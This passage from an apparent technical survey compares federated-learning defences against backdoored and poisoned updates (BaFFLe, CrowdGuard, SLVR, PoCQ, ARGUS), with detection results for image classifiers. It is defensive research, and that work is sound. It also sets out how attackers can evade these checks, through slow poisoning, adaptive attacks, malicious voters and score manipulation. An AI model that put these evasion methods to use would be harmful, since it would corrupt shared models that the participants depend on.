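|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2 to 9 |
| 2 | 90% | 3 to 7 |
| 4 | 90% | 5 |
| 2 | 70% | 5 |
| 3 | 70% | None |
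| 2 | 50% | None |

Honest mistakes narrow the range as much as malicious votes do, and they are likely when clients hold very different data.

The number of malicious voters also varies from round to round. If 100 of the 1,000 clients in the running example are malicious and the server draws ten voters, more than two of the ten will be malicious in about 7% of rounds. With 100 voters, more than a fifth will be malicious in fewer than one round in 1,000. Larger panels are safer, provided the clients can handle the work.

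### Results on photographs and handwriting

Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe with 100 clients on CIFAR-10 and 3,550 on FEMNIST. Ten clients trained in each round and ten voted, with a quorum of five. The model was already accurate when a single client attacked by model replacement. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor made the model label cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds, and no voter had such pictures. On FEMNIST, it made the model label one whole class as another.

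The table compares voting by clients, a check that the server runs on its own small dataset, and a combination of the two. The server holds 1% of the data for CIFAR-10 and about 0.1% for FEMNIST. A false alarm means rejecting a clean model, and a miss means accepting a poisoned one.

| Dataset and history length | False alarms, clients | False alarms, server | False alarms, both | Misses, clients | Misses, server | Misses, both |
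|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 1.4% | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 | 2.9% | 13.6% | 2.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 30 | 1.1% | 2.1% | 1.1% | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| FEMNIST, 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FEMNIST, 20 | 0% | 17.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FEMNIST, 30 | 0% | 22.0% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |

With a history of 20 models, the clients caught every attack and raised far fewer false alarms than the server did alone. But each setting included at most 15 attacks, so the true miss rate could still be about 18%. The FEMNIST attack was also easy to notice, because any voter with examples of the affected class would see the errors.

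The complete failure on FEMNIST with a history of ten is worrying because the vote raised no alarms, so the training run would have looked clean to an operator. Andreina and colleagues attribute the failure to the short history, but the same length worked on CIFAR-10, so a setting that suits one federation may fail in another. An operator could check the settings by planting a backdoor in a copy of the model and asking the voters to judge it.

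The study also tested an attacker who knows the method and adjusts the poisoned model until it passes the check on the attacker's own data. With a history of 20, the combined vote of the clients and server still caught all of these attacks. The clients alone missed 11% of them in one of three divisions of the data, and the server alone missed 33% in two of the three. The attacker cannot see the voters' data, so a model that passes the attacker's check may still fail theirs.

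In the worst cases, though, only about half the voters recognised the adaptive attack. If two of the ten voters had been malicious, and half of the other eight had voted to reject, the four votes would have been one short of the quorum. Andreina and colleagues estimate that the method could tolerate about three malicious voters in such cases, but their calculation leaves out honest voters who wrongly reject clean models. They report no experiment in which voters lied.

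### What an alarm means and what a rollback costs

Most alarms will be false if attacks are rare. Suppose an attacker poisons one round in 500 and the vote always detects it. At a false-alarm rate of 2.9%, the 499 clean rounds produce about 14.5 false alarms, so only about 6% of all alarms are real.

Returning to the previous model is still a sensible response, because false alarms waste only about 3% of the training. But an alarm alone would be poor grounds for abandoning the model or accusing the clients who took part. The server could check an alarm by asking a second panel to vote. If the two panels' mistakes were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall to 0.08%, and about 70% of confirmed alarms would be real. In practice that share would be lower, because an unusual round of honest training could mislead both panels.

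Rollbacks waste more training when attacks are frequent, since each one discards the honest updates too. If ten of the 1,000 clients in the running example are malicious, at least one of them takes part in 65% of rounds. They could make the server throw away about two thirds of the training by sending a crude attack every time. Under secure aggregation, the server would not know which clients to exclude.

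The history also takes up bandwidth. If each model is 10 megabytes, a voter downloads about 200 megabytes, which Andreina and colleagues say compression could reduce to about 20. They save an exchange of messages by having the next round's clients vote just before they start training. If the vote fails, the server discards the model, but the clients who accepted it have already trained from it. Sharing the history also weakens privacy, because voters can use it to recover the aggregates of recent rounds.

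### Attacks the voters may miss

If no voter has data that triggers a backdoor, BaFFLe can detect it only if the backdoor also changes the model's answers on ordinary inputs. The CIFAR-10 attack had such side effects, but a more careful attacker can limit them. *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2024) tested BaFFLe against an attack that keeps the poisoned model close to the global one, and the backdoor reached 80% accuracy. The test used a less mature model than BaFFLe's own main tests did, which probably made detection harder.

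The quorum rule can also leave the few voters who have relevant data unable to reject a model. Suppose five of the 1,000 clients have pictures of green cars and the server asks 100 clients to vote. There is a 41% chance that at least one of the five is asked, but even all five votes would fall far short of a quorum designed to withstand 20 liars. An operator could investigate after a few strong objections and reject the model automatically only when the quorum is reached.

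Early in training, even honest rounds change the model sharply, so the vote would reject many of them. In one experiment, Andreina and colleagues therefore turned BaFFLe on only at round 530, after planting backdoors at rounds 100 and 300. The early backdoors faded quickly, and the vote caught all but one of the later attacks. But some newer kinds of backdoor last for hundreds of rounds, so an operator cannot assume the first accepted models are clean.

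Slow poisoning exploits the way the history moves forward. Suppose honest rounds change the error rate on cars by up to 0.3 points in either direction, and an attacker adds 0.1 points per round. If honest training does not correct this, the error rate is 10 points higher after 100 rounds, although no single change stood out. A history of 20 models covers only about 2 points of that increase. Voters could also compare the new model with a much earlier one, which would reveal the accumulated change if it affected their own examples.

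BaFFLe's experiments used only attacks that planted a backdoor in a single round. A norm bound already blocks many of these attacks and leaves the attacker with slower methods, so adding BaFFLe to a norm bound may help less than its detection rates suggest.

### CrowdGuard: looking inside individual updates

Rieger and colleagues designed CrowdGuard to find backdoors that leave the model's ordinary answers unchanged. Such a backdoor must still alter some of the calculations inside the network, so the voters examine the output of every layer in each client's model before the models are averaged.

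A voter runs its own examples through the global model and through each client's newly trained model. For each layer, it measures how far the client's model has moved from the global one and divides this by the same distance for the voter's own model. It then subtracts 1 and squares the result, keeping the original sign. If the voter's own distance is 0.20, a model at 0.22 scores 0.01 and a model at 0.30 scores 0.25, so squaring makes large differences stand out more from small ones.

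The voter reduces these scores to one number per model and compares the numbers above the median with those below it. If the two groups differ significantly in statistical tests, the voter splits the models into two clusters, removes the smaller cluster and repeats the tests on the rest.

Sharing individual models with other clients would normally expose private data. CrowdGuard prevents this by examining the models inside trusted execution environments on the clients' machines and averaging them inside another on the server. The hardware keeps the models confidential, but a malicious client can still corrupt its own vote by feeding its environment false data.

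A simple majority vote would be fragile. With 20 voters, nine of them malicious, one mistake by an honest voter leaves ten votes against a poisoned model, one short of a majority. Each CrowdGuard voter therefore submits a full list of verdicts. The server divides the lists into two clusters, keeps the larger one and adopts the most common list within it. This works only if most voters are honest and agree closely.

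In almost every test on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, CrowdGuard removed all the poisoned models and kept all the honest ones, even when 49 of 100 clients were malicious. The exception was the first round of training from a randomly initialized model, when it accepted every model, but the backdoor had no effect that early. Attackers who imitated honest models' internal outputs also failed. The results are strong, but they come from CrowdGuard's designers and cover only two datasets of small images.

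When a round is attacked, CrowdGuard keeps the honest updates that BaFFLe would discard. Examining 20 models took 29.5 seconds inside the protected hardware and 18.1 seconds on an ordinary processor. At the protected hardware's speed, a voter in the running example would need about two and a half minutes to examine 100 models. Each voter would also download 400 megabytes per round, which is practical for hospitals but not for most phones.

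### SLVR: testing updates under secure computation

*SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) replaces the protected hardware with secure multiparty computation, in which several computers jointly calculate a result without seeing the inputs. Each client splits its update and a few labelled examples into random-looking shares and sends them to these computers. The examples therefore leave the client, but an attacker would need to control at least half of the computers to reconstruct them.

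For each update, the computers pick a committee of clients and use the committee's examples to measure how much the update improves on the previous global model. They take a trimmed mean of the scores, keep the best-scoring updates and apply a norm bound, which matters most early in training, when accuracy is an unreliable sign of an attack. They make only the final aggregate public.

If c clients are malicious, the committee has 2c + 1 members, so most members are honest. However, the protocol removes only c/2 scores from each end before averaging, so false scores can remain in the average. Suppose c is 2 and both malicious clients sit on a committee of five. They give an honest update −1 and a poisoned one +1, the lowest and highest possible scores.

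| Update | Honest scores | Malicious scores | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | −1, −1 | −0.32 | 0.01 |
| Poisoned | −0.06, −0.05, −0.04 | 1, 1 | 0.30 | −0.04 |

The trimmed mean ranks the poisoned update higher, while the median would rank the two correctly. This is a worst case. With ten malicious clients among 100, a committee has 21 members, and the protocol removes the five highest and five lowest scores. Only about 0.5% of randomly chosen committees would have more than five malicious members.

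In their tests, Choi and colleagues let malicious committee members give these extreme scores. After 500 rounds on CIFAR-10, with 10 of the 100 clients malicious, the model trained with SLVR was about 73% accurate under the strongest attack designed against SLVR. Models trained with four simpler checks were only 12% to 29% accurate when each check faced an attack designed against it. Under ordinary attacks, all the methods did about equally well.

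SLVR also adapted when some clients switched from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers. Checks with thresholds set on fixed public data rejected those clients' updates as too large, whereas SLVR could test the updates on current examples. The researchers turned off SLVR's own norm bound for this experiment, and it might have rejected the same updates.

These results concern attacks that reduce overall accuracy. A backdoored update that improves ordinary accuracy would get a good score, so SLVR does not replace a check for backdoors.

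The computation is slow. For ten clients with a ResNet-18 model and ten test examples each, the accuracy check took about four minutes on a simulated fast local network and 35 minutes on a slower wide-area one. The norm check took another three and a half to seven minutes. These timings assume that the computers follow the protocol. The accuracy check must be run for each pairing of an update with a committee member, which means 30 pairs for ten clients and would mean 2,100 for 100 clients if ten were malicious.

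### Votes that other clients can check

Voters who test updates on private data cannot easily prove that they voted honestly. Two simpler schemes share this problem and also reveal individual updates to other clients. In *FedReview* (2024), clients who did not train in the round rank the updates by loss on their own data, and the server removes suspect updates by majority vote. In *FIDELIS* (2025), clients apply a shared judge model and record signed votes on a blockchain, and an update needs more than half the votes to be accepted. The signature shows who cast a vote, but not whether the client calculated it correctly.

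*PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) makes votes checkable in federations without a central server. Each voter compares an update with the others it has received, using the lengths of four layers and the update's overall direction, and publishes these measurements with its vote. Other participants can recompute the measurements and identify a voter that misreported them. The method took 125 milliseconds per voter per round, compared with 253 and 1,530 milliseconds for two earlier schemes that retrain each update and measure its accuracy on private data.

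When no attack was under way, the earlier schemes also excluded 10% and 81% of honest contributions if clients had dissimilar data, and 40% and 50% if the data were similar. PoCQ excluded less than 1%. But its measurements describe only the shape of an update, so it has the same weakness as other screening rules. With dissimilar data, it caught none of the updates from the A Little Is Enough attack. Abed and colleagues did not test backdoors.

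*Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGUS, a system in which voters look for evidence of the backdoor itself. Clients exchange models directly with a few neighbours, and each client searches a neighbour's model for a small pattern that forces a particular answer. If it finds one, it asks that neighbour's other contacts whether they have found a similar pattern. When the trigger is real, clients tend to find similar patterns, while false alarms depend on each client's own data and look random.

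ARGUS rejects a model only when a minimum number of contacts report a similar pattern. The minimum must exceed the expected number of attackers, who might otherwise frame an honest client. It must also be low enough for the honest contacts to reach alone if the attackers deny finding anything.

Requiring this agreement greatly reduced false alarms. In tests on CIFAR-10 with very dissimilar data across 16 clients, two of them malicious, clients that relied on their own searches rejected 82% of the updates they received. When agreement was required, they rejected 14%, about the same as a perfect detector. The backdoor's success rate fell from 78% without a defence to 7%, and accuracy on ordinary images was about 3 points below that of the perfect detector.

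The same approach might help with a global model under secure aggregation, because ten voters independently finding the same pattern would be much stronger evidence than ten votes to reject. Biswas and colleagues did not test this. Like other trigger searches, ARGUS would miss natural triggers such as green cars.
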